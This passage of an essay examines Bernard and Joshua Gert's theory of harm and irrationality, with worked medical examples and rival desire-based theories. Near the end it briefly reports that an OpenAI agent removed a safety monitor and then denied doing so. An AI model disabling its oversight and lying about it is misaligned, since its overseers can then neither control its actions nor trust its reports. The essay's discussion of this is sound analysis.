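Bernard Gert explained harm by what rational people avoid, and irrationality by harm, which is circular. If his son Joshua is right, the circle disappears, because we learn the two concepts separately and then find that they fit together, much as people named the morning star and the evening star before discovering that they were the same planet. Joshua holds that it is necessarily irrational not to be averse to harms, and that we can know this without investigation, but that it isn't true merely because of what the words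 mean.

The approach also responds to the dispute over realism by comparing "harmful" to colour words. "Lemons are yellow" is plainly true, even though we have the concept of yellow only because of how our eyes work. If "harmful" works the same way, statements about harm can be true or false, which would be hard to explain if they merely expressed feelings. The comparison also avoids making harmfulness wholly independent of us, which would make it hard to say how we detect it or why we care about it.

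Joshua needs a response that is to irrationality what seeing yellow is to yellow. He suggests that people automatically interpret one another's behaviour by assigning goals that make sense of it. Occasionally they can find no goal that could justify the harm an action does to the agent, as when a man rubs his palm with sandpaper until it bleeds, for no purpose anyone can discover. On Joshua's account, this failure of interpretation is the response on which the concept of irrationality depends.

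Schueler doubts that failing to find a goal is like seeing a colour. Whether the man with the sandpaper has a goal depends on him, not on the people watching, and his actual goal determines whether they are right about it. If they find no goal, they may not think of what they saw as an action, any more than they would a twitch. If they find one but judge that it isn't worth the harm, they have interpreted him successfully and then applied a standard to his goal, so "irrational" can be analysed and isn't a basic term.

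Joshua answers that people's attempt to interpret an action sometimes fails before they assign it any goal, and that they then see the action as irrational straight away. This may be how they react to the man with the sandpaper, but it doesn't fit Bernard's favourite examples. Everyone knows that the man in the bet cuts off his arm to win a quarter. They call him irrational because a quarter is worth so much less than an arm. Schueler's objection therefore seems to succeed for the cases that matter most to the theory.

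Schueler concentrated on irrationality, so his argument leaves intact the half of Joshua's proposal that concerns harm. If only "harm" is response-dependent, we can still define an irrational action as Gert did, as one that harms the agent without an adequate reason. People would learn what harm is from shared aversions to things such as agony and blindness, without first having to know who is rational, so the definitions would not be circular.

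This version makes the list depend on how human beings respond, and therefore on whether those responses are shared across cultures. One person's indifference doesn't change the list. Anna doesn't mind her worn knee, but its pain and stiffness are still harms, just as a lemon is still yellow when a colour-blind person looks at it. However, if people's reactions to pain and disability differed as much as their tastes in music, they couldn't use the word "harm" consistently.

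## What makes a reason adequate

Gert's list shows which actions need a reason, but not how good the reason has to be. People can agree that losing a leg is a harm and still disagree about what would make up for it.

### What can count as a reason

For Gert, a reason has to be a benefit to someone, so the wish to make an enemy suffer is a motive but not a reason. If a man would enjoy watching his enemy suffer, that enjoyment is a reason, but it is a small benefit compared with the harm of breaking his own hand to get it. If he has to die to hurt his enemy, he won't get the enjoyment, so he doesn't have that reason.

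In *Normativity of Reasons*, a critical notice of Joshua Gert's *Brute Rationality*, Suikkanen (2004) doubts that pleasure always helps justify harming oneself. He imagines a sadist who gets pleasant sensations from seeing people in pain, and asks whether her pleasure could make it at all rational for others to hurt themselves. Both Gerts have to say that it provides some justification. Much of our discomfort with this seems to be moral, because we think she shouldn't enjoy such things and nobody should indulge her. But Bernard Gert kept those judgements apart from judgements about irrationality. He could also say that a moment's pleasure rarely makes up for serious pain, so most people who hurt themselves to please her would still be irrational.

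### How rankings work

Whether a benefit makes up for a harm is sometimes obvious. *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* (Culver and Gert, 1990), an article on when doctors may overrule patients, gives the deliberately ridiculous example of a patient who has a leg amputated to get rid of the mild pain of a wart. Ending the pain is a reason, but nobody deciding rationally thinks it makes up for losing a leg. If the amputation might stop bone cancer from spreading, the patient has an adequate reason for it.

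Most medical decisions are closer than this, and people decide them differently because they rank the harms differently. Suppose Maria and Paul have the same fatal disease and can choose among three treatments. Surgery carries an 8 per cent risk of death but leaves survivors free of pain. A course of drugs carries only a 1 per cent risk but leaves survivors with a constant ache. An older operation is as risky as the surgery and also leaves the ache. Both patients score death as a harm of 100, but Maria scores a lifelong ache at 5 and Paul scores it at 20. If they multiply each harm by its probability and add the results, they get these totals:

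| Treatment | Risk of death | Ache in survivors | Maria's total | Paul's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 8% | No | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Drugs | 1% | Yes | 6.0 | 20.8 |
| Older operation | 8% | Yes | 12.6 | 26.4 |

Maria does best with the drugs and Paul with the surgery, though they agree on the facts and neither has reasoned badly. The two treatments come out equal when the ache is scored at about 7. The surgery carries the same risk of death as the older operation but without the ache, so anyone who counts pain as a harm will prefer it. A patient who chooses the older operation therefore needs some further reason, such as being unable to afford anything else.

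The scores are only an illustration, and Gert didn't think rational people must choose whatever has the lowest total. Surgery is rationally allowed for Maria too, since plenty of people would accept its extra risk to escape the ache. Choosing it would be personally irrational only if she believed escaping the ache was not an adequate reason for that risk.

Gert (2011) argued in *The Usefulness of a Comprehensive Systematic Moral Theory* that no ranking is uniquely correct. Even people who think only pleasure and pain matter have no accepted way to decide how much pleasure makes up for a given pain, or how to weigh intense pain for a few against milder pain for many. Adding death and freedom makes agreement even less likely. But he also held that rational people's rankings differ only within limits.

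Adding up scores can't set those limits. Unlike choosing the older operation, amputating a leg to cure a wart achieves something that keeping the leg doesn't. A patient who scored curing the wart at 50 and keeping the leg at 10 would calculate that amputation was the better choice. Gert can call him irrational only by ruling out that ranking.

### Counting otherwise rational people

According to *Bernard Gert, Common Morality Part II, The Moral Theory*, the test for an adequate reason in Gert's 2004 book is whether a significant number of otherwise rational people regard it as adequate. Maria's and Paul's reasons pass easily, but the reason for amputating the leg fails.

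For Gert, an irrational action is one that nobody should do. This is hard to maintain about something that many sensible people would do knowing what it involved, so the number of people who would do it bears on whether it is irrational.

The word "otherwise" prevents circularity. If accepting an unusual reason were enough to make someone irrational, every dissenter would be excluded and the majority would always be unanimous. We therefore have to judge people by the rest of their conduct. A woman who holds down a job, looks after her health and avoids obvious dangers counts as otherwise rational, whatever she thinks about surgery. So does a man who is sensible about everything except his wart. His view of the wart is counted, but it doesn't prevail because hardly anyone shares it.

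It is less clear how many people are enough. Culver and Gert's phrase "any significant group of competent people" is no more precise. On Joshua Gert's definition, an action is irrational only when virtually everyone would regard it as irrational, so a fairly small minority can make it rational by disagreeing. A low threshold also suits Bernard Gert's reluctance to call actions irrational. One dissenter in a million is presumably too few and one in ten is presumably enough, but neither philosopher's wording settles the cases in between.

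A low threshold can still seem unfair to people who are alone in their beliefs. Jehovah's Witnesses, who number in the millions, refuse blood transfusions because they believe God forbids them. A patient with no religious community might reach the same belief by himself and refuse a transfusion because he expects eternal life in return. It would be strange if his refusal were irrational merely because he had no congregation. Gert can avoid this result by counting the people who would accept the exchange, not those who share the belief. A great many people would give up some years on earth if they were convinced they would gain eternal life. Whether the belief itself is rational is a separate question, and it applies equally to the patient and the Witnesses.

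The head count also makes which self-harming actions are rational depend partly on what people want, though it doesn't change the list of harms. Its results may depend on which population we count.

### The competent patient

Gert also gave a more permissive rule for medicine. He agreed with standard legal and medical practice that any reason a competent patient regards as adequate is adequate, so one such patient's judgment is enough. He didn't want to call anything irrational that a competent person would regard as rational.

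The rule is hard to reconcile with Gert's article with Culver. Culver and Gert consider patients competent to decide about a treatment if they understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to them and realise that they are being asked to decide. A competent patient may even decide by flipping a coin. Competence therefore doesn't guarantee a rational decision, and Culver and Gert describe two competent patients whose refusals they consider seriously irrational.

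One patient is a severely depressed man who refuses food and fluids because he wants to die. Several drugs have failed, and his doctors recommend electroconvulsive therapy, which passes a current through the brain. He understands that the therapy would probably help and that he will die without food. He once enjoyed life, but he doesn't want to be cured. The other patient wants to live and be cured, but is terrified of the same therapy. He knows it has at least a 60 to 70 per cent chance of curing him and very slight risks, while untreated depression gives him a 20 to 30 per cent risk of death. He calls his fear stupid, yet he can't bring himself to sign the consent form.

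The competent-patient rule classifies the frightened man's refusal as irrational, as expected, because he doesn't regard his fear as an adequate reason. The refusal of the man who wants to die is harder to classify. Death would end his misery, which is a reason in Gert's sense, and he may well regard it as adequate. If so, the rule makes his refusal rational. But Culver and Gert think it is seriously irrational, because treatment would very probably end the same misery and give him back a life he used to enjoy.

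The two positions fit together best if the head count defines adequacy and the competent-patient rule guides doctors in ordinary cases. Much of the article supports this reading. Culver and Gert think doctors should respect a competent patient's refusal if it is rational or only mildly irrational. They would allow forced treatment only when refusing would lead to death or serious, permanent disability, nobody would benefit enough to compensate for that harm, and the refusal would still be irrational after counting the harm of using force.

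Another way to reconcile them, proposed by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, is to raise the standard of competence when a choice is dangerous. A patient might then be competent to accept a safe, life-saving operation but not to refuse it. Culver and Gert object that competence would then depend on the decision rather than the person making it. Against a similar proposal by James Drane, they imagine two doctors who agree about what a patient understands and why he refuses further tests, but disagree about how dangerous his illness is. On Drane's scale, the doctors would also disagree about whether he is competent.

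This matters because Gert's rule would be empty if the standard of competence already included a judgement about rationality. If choosing irrationally made patients incompetent, competent patients would have adequate reasons by definition. Courts sometimes seem to reason this way. *Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and best Interests* describes cases in which English courts in effect treated the apparent irrationality of refusing food as proof that patients with anorexia lacked capacity, although judges affirm that capable patients have a right to decide irrationally. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 is stricter. As *Misaligned hope and conviction in health care* explains, it requires both an inability to make the decision and an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain that causes this inability.

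Buchanan and Brock objected to Gert's approach on practical grounds. If doctors could overrule competent patients for being irrational, they would abuse the power, and patients with unusual values would find their choices dismissed by people who didn't share them. Culver and Gert answered that clinicians and courts can adopt a precise definition and stick to it. That seems optimistic, because the definition depends on a "significant" number of people, and nobody treating a patient will count them. Culver and Gert's requirement that the harm be grave and bring no compensating benefit probably protects patients better than the definition does.

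In *Irrational People Have Rights Too*, Appel raises a related worry that the usual tests of capacity rely so heavily on reasoning that they deny autonomy to patients who have firm, long-standing preferences but can't explain them to a doctor's satisfaction. Gert's account is more favorable to these patients than its vocabulary suggests. Even if Paul can't say why he would rather risk surgery than live with an ache, the relief surgery offers is still a reason, and other people's rankings still make it an adequate one.

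### Justifying and requiring force

An adequate reason makes it rational to accept a harm, but refusing the harm may still be rational. Gert explained this by distinguishing two kinds of force a reason can have. As Stratton-Lake reports, every reason has justifying force, the power to make an otherwise irrational action rational, and its strength depends only on how much harm the action avoids or how much benefit it brings. Only reasons that concern the agent's own harms and benefits also have requiring force, the power to make it irrational not to act on them.

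A reason's requiring force doesn't depend on whether the agent cares about it. Joshua Gert's *Accounting for our actual normative judgments* (2009) treats it as common sense that a patient is irrational to refuse a medicine that would restore her to perfect health and a happy life, even if she is indifferent to that prospect.

Joshua's main argument for separating the two forces concerns forty children in danger from hunger and disease. It would be rational to risk your life smuggling food and medicine to them through a war zone, and also rational to stay at home. Now suppose you could have the same chance of saving forty children by giving $200 to a charity. People who keep the money may be selfish, but we don't usually call them irrational.

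These judgements conflict if every reason has a single strength and it is always irrational to act on the weaker reason. Since it is rational to risk death for the children, saving them must matter at least as much as avoiding that risk. Since it is rational to keep the $200, the money must matter at least as much as saving them. Then $200 must matter at least as much as avoiding a risk of death, so it would be rational to cross the war zone for $200.

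Separating the forces removes the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* entry gives a rule that philosophers have built on Joshua's distinction: an option is allowed unless the requiring force behind some alternative outweighs the justifying force behind the option. Suppose that saving the children has a justifying force of 1,000 and a requiring force of 0, that avoiding the risk of death has 500 of each, and that $200 has 5 of each. Crossing the war zone for the children is allowed, by 1,000 to 500. So is staying at home, by 500 to 0, and so is keeping the money, by 5 to 0. But crossing the war zone for $200 is irrational, because its justifying force of 5 is outweighed by the requiring force of 500 behind avoiding the risk of death. Saving four thousand children would have far more justifying force, but its requiring force would still be 0.

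The encyclopedia applies the rule to morality, where the roles of self-interest and other people's interests are roughly reversed. The prospect of severe burns can make it morally permissible not to enter a burning building to save a child, but it doesn't make staying outside a duty. In Gert's account of rationality, other people's interests can justify a sacrifice without requiring it.

### Objections to separating the forces

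Joshua supports the distinction by comparing it with consent. A patient's consent can make it morally permissible for a surgeon to cut her open, but consent alone never obliges him to operate. Tenenbaum (2007), in *Brute Requirements*, finds the comparison unpersuasive. He argues that morality has this structure only if it is concerned almost entirely with duties to others, and that nothing similar is true of reasons in general. He also sees no independent justification for claiming that one reason can have two widely different strengths. He finds it easier to understand why a rational person might limit the claims that other people's projects make on her own.

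Tenenbaum also worries that the distinction lets people switch between options arbitrarily. A woman might risk her life for forty children on Monday and refuse to give $200 to save forty others on Tuesday because she wants a new coat. Given the two forces, each choice is rational, but together they look bizarre. Joshua Gert (2007), in *Reply to Tenenbaum*, says that objective rationality concerns the relative values of things as possible trade-offs, while subjective rationality also takes account of a person's motives and beliefs. He can therefore say that neither trade-off is bad and look for the oddity in her state of mind. Separating the two kinds of rationality is reasonable, but it means that the two forces don't explain everything that seems odd about her choices.

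Suikkanen argues against the claim that other people's interests have no requiring force. He thinks a bystander who ignores a drowning man's pleas, when just throwing a rope would save the man, seems deranged and not merely selfish. Joshua comes close to accepting this, and suggests that such reasons may have a little requiring force. If saving each life in the example above had a requiring force of 0.1, the forty children together would have 4. Keeping the $200 would still be rational, by 5 to 4, but it would be irrational for the bystander to refuse to throw the rope when throwing it would do him no harm. Bernard Gert can't make this concession, because on his account the bystander suffers no harm and so needs no reason for doing nothing. He could reply that we call the bystander deranged because we are appalled by him, but people also wonder whether something is wrong with the bystander's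 mind.

Suikkanen also objects that if the two forces are independent, as an object's colour and weight are, it is puzzling that every reason with requiring force also has justifying force. He adds that neither force helps much in making a decision. Justifying force only determines what a person may do, which leaves far too many options, and requiring force is absent from most choices, such as which career to follow. Gert would probably accept the point about guidance, because his account is meant to identify actions that nobody should do and leaves people to choose among the rest.

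Suikkanen's explanation of the forty children uses only one kind of strength. In the real world, he notes, about 350 million children need help. If their needs always took priority, nobody would have a life of her own. People therefore have strong reasons to keep some room for their own projects, and within it they may spend $200 on themselves. He adds that our intuitions would change if only forty children in the world needed help. They probably would, but the change might be in our moral judgment. We would think much worse of someone who kept the money, without thinking that he had harmed himself or that his friends should have talked him out of it for his own sake.

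Another rival to the two forces appeals to the difficulty of comparing some options. Chang thinks that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and yet they aren't exactly equal. A career in law and one in philosophy may be on a par, and an extra $100 a year in philosophy wouldn't make it the better choice, as it would if the two were exactly equal. This describes Maria's choice of treatment well, but the $200 is harder to explain this way. Tucker (2022) points out that it can be permissible to buy a car even though giving the money to an effective charity would be better. If one option is better than the other, they are neither equal nor on a par, so something else must explain why a person may choose the worse one.

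### Switches and weights

Chang's argument that reasons vary in strength, rather than being all-or-nothing, rests on her root-canal example, in which the hope of understanding Hegel counts slightly in favour of the operation but couldn't justify it. Gert can reply that his definition requires only that a reason be able to justify *some* action, and the same hope might justify inhaling a slightly risky dose of the gas given for the operation.

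Chang answers by imagining the self-harming action that needs the least justification, and a benefit, such as a tingle of pleasure, that is just too small to justify it. The tingle would still count slightly in the action's favour, although it couldn't make any irrational action rational.

She thinks Gert was wrong to infer what reasons are from the one purpose for which we need them. We need reasons only when we are about to harm ourselves, and the reason then has to make the action rational. But a reason can also support an action without being enough to make it rational, just as a muddy footprint can support the belief that the gardener broke in without being enough to make that belief rational.

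Chang considers a more charitable reading, on which only *adequate* reasons have to make an action rational and lesser reasons can still count in its favour. She rejects it because Gert's 1998 book doesn't say what would make something a lesser reason for a particular action, and because the reading would leave his theory without a unifying idea. But Gert's earlier article with Culver supports the charitable reading. They write that ending the pain of a wart is a reason for amputating the leg, though an inadequate one, and that a person can have a reason to take a walk even though taking a walk needs no justification. Gert seems to have treated reasons as varying in strength when he discussed patients, even if his formal definition treats them as all-or-nothing.

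Most of Gert's account still holds if we give reasons weights throughout and judge adequacy by their total. Suppose an operation would slightly ease a woman's back pain, slightly improve her balance and let her stop taking a drug that makes her drowsy. Each benefit alone might not be worth the risk, but all three together could be. We can then use the head count to check whether enough otherwise rational people would accept the risk for all three.

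Accepting that reasons have weights also wouldn't commit Gert to saying that people must do whatever they have most reason to do. Chang notes that one action can be more rational than another without being rationally required. For example, a person may have far more reason to give $200 to save forty children than to keep the money, and may still not be irrational to keep it.

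## How far the standard is independent of preferences

On Gert's account, losing an arm harms a man even if he wants to lose it. But the account also relies on what rational people avoid and how they rank the harms, so preferences must matter somewhere in it. Comparing it with theories that make everything depend on preferences shows where they matter.

### Hume, Brandt and Rawls

David Hume gave the boldest of these theories in the eighteenth century. He held that people can use reason to discover facts and find means to their ends, but not to determine what to want. He thought a man could, without going against reason, care more about a scratched finger than about the whole world, or prefer what he admits is the lesser good for himself. As Michael Smith explains in *Reason and Desire*, Hume thought a desire could be irrational only because of the beliefs behind it. In an example from Bernard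 Williams, a man wants to mix petrol with tonic and drink it because he thinks the petrol is gin. If he knew it was petrol and still wanted to drink it for its own sake, his desire would not be irrational on Hume's view.

Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, divides modern desire-based theories of reasons into two kinds. On an instrumental theory, people have a reason to do whatever might help to fulfil one of their present desires. On a deliberative theory, they have a reason to do whatever they would be motivated to do if they knew the relevant facts and had thought the matter through. Parfit rejects both, but suggests that many people accept them because what people want is usually worth achieving, so value-based theories also imply that people have some reason to fulfil most of their desires. But desire-based and value-based theories often differ on what people have most reason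 to do.

Richard Brandt developed a detailed deliberative theory, in which a desire is rational if it survives a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. In this procedure, a person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly. Suppose a dog bit a woman when she was four and she has avoided dogs ever since. If her aversion fades as she pictures how rarely dogs bite, it was irrational. Brandt put no further limit on what she may want. According to Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, he argued for acting rationally on the grounds that it satisfies our desires as fully as possible, whatever they are. For instance, someone with an irrational aversion to going outside can't enjoy the holiday in the Bahamas that he longs for.

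John Rawls held that a person's good depends on the plan for her whole life that she would choose after careful reflection and with full knowledge of the facts. She should take effective means to her ends, prefer a plan that achieves everything another plan does and more, and prefer the plan more likely to succeed. She should also care equally about all parts of her life and not discount an experience merely because of when it occurs. None of these principles determines which ends she should have, and Rawls accepted that counting blades of grass could be the best life for the mathematician in his example.

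### A coherent wish to suffer

Gert objects to all these theories with the example of a man who, after full consideration, wants above all to die as painfully as possible. A follower of Hume would find no false belief behind this desire. The man could go through Brandt's procedure, picture the pain repeatedly, and want it as much as before. He could plan his death as efficiently as Rawls's principles require. His desire is also coherent. Hubin's *Irrational Desires* sets aside desires that are logically impossible to satisfy, such as the wish to prove a theorem that has no proof, but a wish for pain is easy to satisfy.

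Some theories hold that a person's informed desires determine what is rational for them. Under these theories, a man whose informed desires weigh against taking a painkiller would be irrational to take one. But a sister who loved him would beg him to take it, so these theories fail Gert's test about advice.

Brandt could answer that no such desire would survive his procedure. Perhaps none would, but Parfit, who used a similar case in *On What Matters*, thought this kind of desire possible. According to *Parfit, Derek* (2012), a set of reading notes on the book, he thought so because "we can want what we know will be bad for us". Brandt's answer would also make taking the painkiller rational only because human psychology happens to work that way. The sister would give the same advice without knowing whether her brother's desire had survived.

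A better reply is that her advice shows what she thinks is good for her brother, which may not be what is rational for him. People often advise friends against things they don't consider irrational, such as marrying someone dull. Gert can answer that his definition covers only actions that every informed rational person would advise against, and some people would be happy for a friend to make such a marriage. A defender of the desire-based view can still insist that "rational" just means "effective at getting what one wants", and no example can refute a choice about how to use a word. But calling an action irrational in that sense is no guide to whether anyone should try to prevent it. A standard of harm has to provide that guidance, so Gert's argument is good enough for anyone looking for such a standard.

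Michael Smith tried to narrow the gap between the two approaches. In *Bernard Gert's Complex Hybrid Conception of Rationality*, Smith (2002) defended a desire-based theory and, according to Wordtrade, argued that it could accommodate the main attractions of Gert's theory. Elsewhere he has argued that a rational person's desires must be coherent and unified as well as informed, which would exclude many strange desires. But a person's desires can be unified around a wish to suffer if all the others serve it. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects his earlier account of how people can criticise desires for things wanted for their own sake, and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

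Joshua Gert found a different fault in theories that define reasons by what would motivate an ideal person. Miller reports that he thinks these theories rest on the false assumption that a given fact would motivate every such person to the same degree. He holds that a range of degrees is acceptable, bounded by the reason's requiring force at one end and its justifying force at the other. Two informed people can both be rational even if one is ready to risk her life for forty starving children and the other feels no inclination to help. With a person's own agony, even the lowest acceptable degree of aversion is high, and the man who wants to die in pain has less than that.

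### Pain on Tuesdays and pain in the future

Parfit's best-known example is less extreme. A man dislikes pain as much as anyone and takes care to avoid it, but he doesn't care about pain he will suffer on any future Tuesday. In the version Hauke retells in *Against Subjectivism*, the man chooses a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He may even know that he will regret it. He is right about all the facts and acts on what he wants, so a theory based on his present desires implies that his choice is rational.

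In his second case, Parfit imagines knowing that some event will put him in agony later and, even after ideal deliberation, having no desire to avoid it. He argues that everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, and that theories based on desires are false because they can't account for that reason. Sobel (2011) examines this argument in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*. The argument holds even if agony by definition includes a strong desire for it to stop, because Parfit would have that desire only once the agony began. It threatens what Lin (2017), in *Future Desires, the Agony Argument, and Subjectivism about Reasons*, calls presentist theories, which base present reasons on present desires.

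Smith answered that ignoring pain because it falls on a Tuesday is arbitrary and makes a person's desires less unified. Parfit replied that a preference between two ordeals is arbitrary only if nothing about the ordeals gives a reason for it. Smith therefore has to say that an ordeal's date gives no reason to care about it less, but that its being less painful does. Parfit thought that anyone who says this has already accepted that some things are worth wanting or avoiding in themselves, which desire-based theories deny.

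Sobel proposes that if a person will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help bring it about. On Tuesday the patient will badly want the pain to stop, so on Monday he has a reason to choose the Wednesday operation. The principle does not determine what anyone should want in the first place. Sobel compares it with the rule that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk should prefer tea to milk, which people have always thought compatible with desire-based theories. If Parfit insists that a theory with this principle is no longer subjective, Sobel would stop calling it subjective and keep the theory. Rawls's requirement that people care equally about all parts of their lives has much the same effect.

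Sobel seems right, so Parfit's cases refute only theories that ignore future desires. But future desires can give a person an earlier reason to avoid agony because a person in agony always dislikes it at the time, and people don't always dislike the other harms. Suppose a young man can't be bothered to wear a mask when he works with solvents, loses his sense of smell and never misses it. He has no later desire that could give him an earlier reason, so on Sobel's theory he may have had no reason to wear the mask. On Gert's account, he needed a reason for not protecting himself. Similarly, a man who is indifferent to dying in his sleep tonight will have no desires tomorrow if he dies. Gert's list and the best desire-based theories differ about people like these, who are surely more common than people who want agony.

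### Street's defence of the eccentric

In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Sharon Street defended the man who ignores Tuesdays. As Richard Chappell reports in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she distinguishes two ways of understanding him. He may be indifferent only to *future* Tuesdays, in which case his preferences change at midnight and he regrets having scheduled the operation. His earlier and later selves are then effectively in conflict, since on Monday he arranges for his Tuesday self to suffer. Or his indifference may last through Tuesday itself, so that he lies on the operating table untroubled.

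Street thinks that once we describe such a person fully, he seems less like a confused human being and more like a creature with concerns very different from ours. In her view, he need not be making any mistake, because what matters to someone depends on the attitudes he starts from, and those could have been different.

If the man is untroubled during the operation, Gert can agree that the pain gives him no reason to avoid it. Parfit held that a sensation is bad only if the person dislikes it, and a man who doesn't dislike what he feels on Tuesday isn't in pain. But if he changes at midnight, he will be in agony. Street may still be right that his choice on Monday was not a mistake by his own standards, but Gert needs only that every informed rational person who cared about the man would urge him to take the Wednesday appointment, however coherent his desires are. Street's defence of the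 man is a greater problem for Parfit, who thinks that the nature of agony gives everyone a reason to avoid it, and that the man is failing to respond to that reason.

Street's view also implies that Gert's whole list depends on what people happen to be like, though it depends on people in general, so one eccentric can't change it. If everyone had been indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, nobody would have told the man to wait until Wednesday, and Gert would have had no grounds for counting that pain as something all rational people avoid.

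### Desires and the reasons that come with them

People usually have some reason to get what they want. For Gert, that reason is the benefit that satisfying the desire would bring someone or the harm it would prevent, never the desire itself. Parfit similarly thinks that when fulfilling a desire would be pleasant, or leaving it unfulfilled would be distressing or distracting, these facts are the reasons and the desire is not.

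A stronger desire does not always come with a stronger reason. Suppose one collector badly wants a rare stamp but will get no pleasure from owning it, while another wants it only mildly but will enjoy it for years. The second has the better reason to buy it, unless the first would be miserable without it.

Strong desires can therefore matter indirectly, through the distress they cause. Some people feel for years that a healthy leg doesn't belong to them, and they suffer badly from wanting it removed. On Gert's account, the desire gives them no reason for the operation, but ending their suffering does. Someone who wants a leg removed on a whim doesn't have that reason. For those who do, whether it is adequate depends on how bad the suffering is, how likely the operation is to end it and whether a gentler treatment would work.

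Chang complains that Gert's formal definition of a reason settles too quickly whether desires can be reasons. On that definition, anyone who thinks they can has the wrong concept of a reason, rather than a real disagreement with Gert. Chang finds Gert's view more appealing as a substantive claim about reasons, which people can test against examples.

The claim is plausible for whims but less so for lifelong projects. Copp asked whether desires, values and life plans can provide reasons that affect what is rational. A scholar might be ruining her eyesight to finish a dictionary of a dead language, although she no longer enjoys the work and nobody will use the book. Gert can say that giving up would make her miserable, and that avoiding misery is a reason to continue. But she would be miserable because the dictionary matters to her, so it is odd to say that the dictionary matters only because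 she would be miserable without finishing it. If she would feel fine a week after stopping, Gert has to call her persistence irrational, which many people would hesitate to do.

### Where preferences affect the verdicts

An individual's preferences do not affect what is on the list. If the authorities take away a woman's passport, she loses some freedom even if she never meant to travel.

Gert considered the harms on his list objective, but he also made them depend on the shared attitudes of rational people, so it is unclear what would count as a harm if those attitudes changed. Suppose a chemical in the water made everyone indifferent to blindness. If a harm is whatever rational people avoid at the time, blindness would stop being a harm. But if we define harm by what rational people avoid as they are now, blindness would still be a harm even though nobody cared about it, just as lemons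 would presumably still be yellow after an epidemic of colour-blindness. Gert's wording fits the first definition better, but the second is more useful for judging anything that might itself change people's attitudes on a large scale, such as a chatbot that millions of people consult.

People's rankings of the harms affect which trade-offs are adequate, but a change in one person's ranking has a limited effect. Maria had to choose between drugs that would leave her with an ache and riskier surgery that wouldn't, and the drugs suited her better. If the ache comes to seem twice as bad to her, her total harm for the drugs rises from 6.0 to 10.9, above the 8.0 for surgery, so surgery becomes the better choice for her. Both treatments are still rationally allowed, because enough otherwise rational people would accept either. Only a change in many people's rankings would alter that, unless her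 doctors apply Gert's more permissive rule for competent patients.

A person's tastes determine what gives them pleasure or pain. If one diner enjoys the burn of chilli and another hates it, a cook who slips some into their soup causes pain only to the second. Sobel argues in *Pain for Objectivists* (2005) that nobody has yet found a plausible way to explain reasons of taste without basing them on desires. Parfit and T. M. Scanlon had tried to base them on pleasure and pain. But if liking a sensation is a kind of desire, pleasure and pain depend on desires too.

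Parfit denied that likings are desires, because a person can want to avoid a pain next year but can dislike only a sensation she is having now. He also argued that she can satisfy her desire not to be in pain either by losing the sensation or by ceasing to dislike it, but she cannot satisfy a dislike. In his 2011 chapter, Sobel answers that this shows only that disliking a sensation differs from wanting to be free of a disliked sensation, and that both could still be kinds of desire. He adds that to find out which of two experiences someone likes more, we have to ask which she prefers for its feel alone. Roger Crisp objected that a person who had never felt serious pain might briefly want it for its novelty without enjoying it. Sobel replies that this person wants the novelty and not the feeling.

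Sobel's argument is fairly convincing, but it makes Gert's standard only slightly less independent of preferences. Even if likings are desires, they are reactions to a sensation the person is having at the time, so she already knows what it is like. Her likings can differ from what she chose beforehand, what she said she wanted and what she approved of.

### How the verdicts change for Anna

Anna, the runner, dislikes the ache in her worn knee when she climbs stairs, but she does not want to get rid of the condition. Her dislike makes the ache a pain, and pain is on Gert's list of harms whether or not she wants to avoid it.

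Death, disability and loss of freedom are harms regardless of what a person wants or likes. Pain and loss of pleasure are also harms regardless of what she wants, but her likes and dislikes determine whether she suffers them. Her likes and dislikes can also create or remove a reason for accepting a harm, and her ranking can affect whether she thinks that reason is adequate. The table shows how Gert's account would apply to Anna if one thing about her changed at a time. It assumes that her enjoyment of running was an adequate reason to begin with.

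| Change in Anna | Is the worn knee still a harm? | Is it rational for her to keep running? |
|---|---|---|
| She comes to want a ruined knee for its own sake | Yes | Yes, because she enjoys running; the new desire adds no reason |
| She stops disliking the ache | Yes, because of the stiffness | Yes, and there is less harm to justify |
| She decides that walking well matters far more than enjoying a run | Yes | It is still rationally allowed, but personally irrational if she no longer thinks her enjoyment an adequate reason |
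| She stops enjoying running | Yes | No, unless she has another reason |

If Anna stops enjoying her runs, she may still want to go out every morning, purely from habit. By a standard based on her desires, running might still be rational. On Gert's account, it becomes irrational because she no longer gets anything in return for the damage to her knee, even though that damage is no worse.

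## How AI systems are now taught what harm is

An individual's wants never decide what is on Gert's list of harms, but they have a much larger role in training chatbots. Developers teach their models about harm partly through judgements of which answer is better and partly through written rules.

### Judgements and written rules

Preference training turns judgements about an AI system's answers into scores. The judgements may come from paid workers, other AI models or users, who can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. They cover many things that nobody has written a rule about, such as how gently to break bad news.

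The rules appear in long public documents, often called model specifications. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers around the world have begun to publish them, but that there is little independent guidance on how to write one. Two of the most detailed are OpenAI's Model Spec, which covers the models behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude.

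Developers also use such documents to produce judgements. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes how Claude uses the constitution to write practice conversations and rank possible answers to a request. The ranking works much like ordinary preference training, except that the judge is supposed to compare the answers by a written standard. When Anna asks about racing on her sore shin, a judge who goes by his own liking may pick the cheerful answer, while one applying a rule against careless medical reassurance should pick the cautious one. Both judgements enter training in the same form, so comparing answers doesn't by itself make a standard of harm depend on preferences; what matters is the criterion the judges use.

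Writing a rule down doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. Anthropic warns that Claude's answers might not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A week before the latest revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

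### People prefer flattering advice

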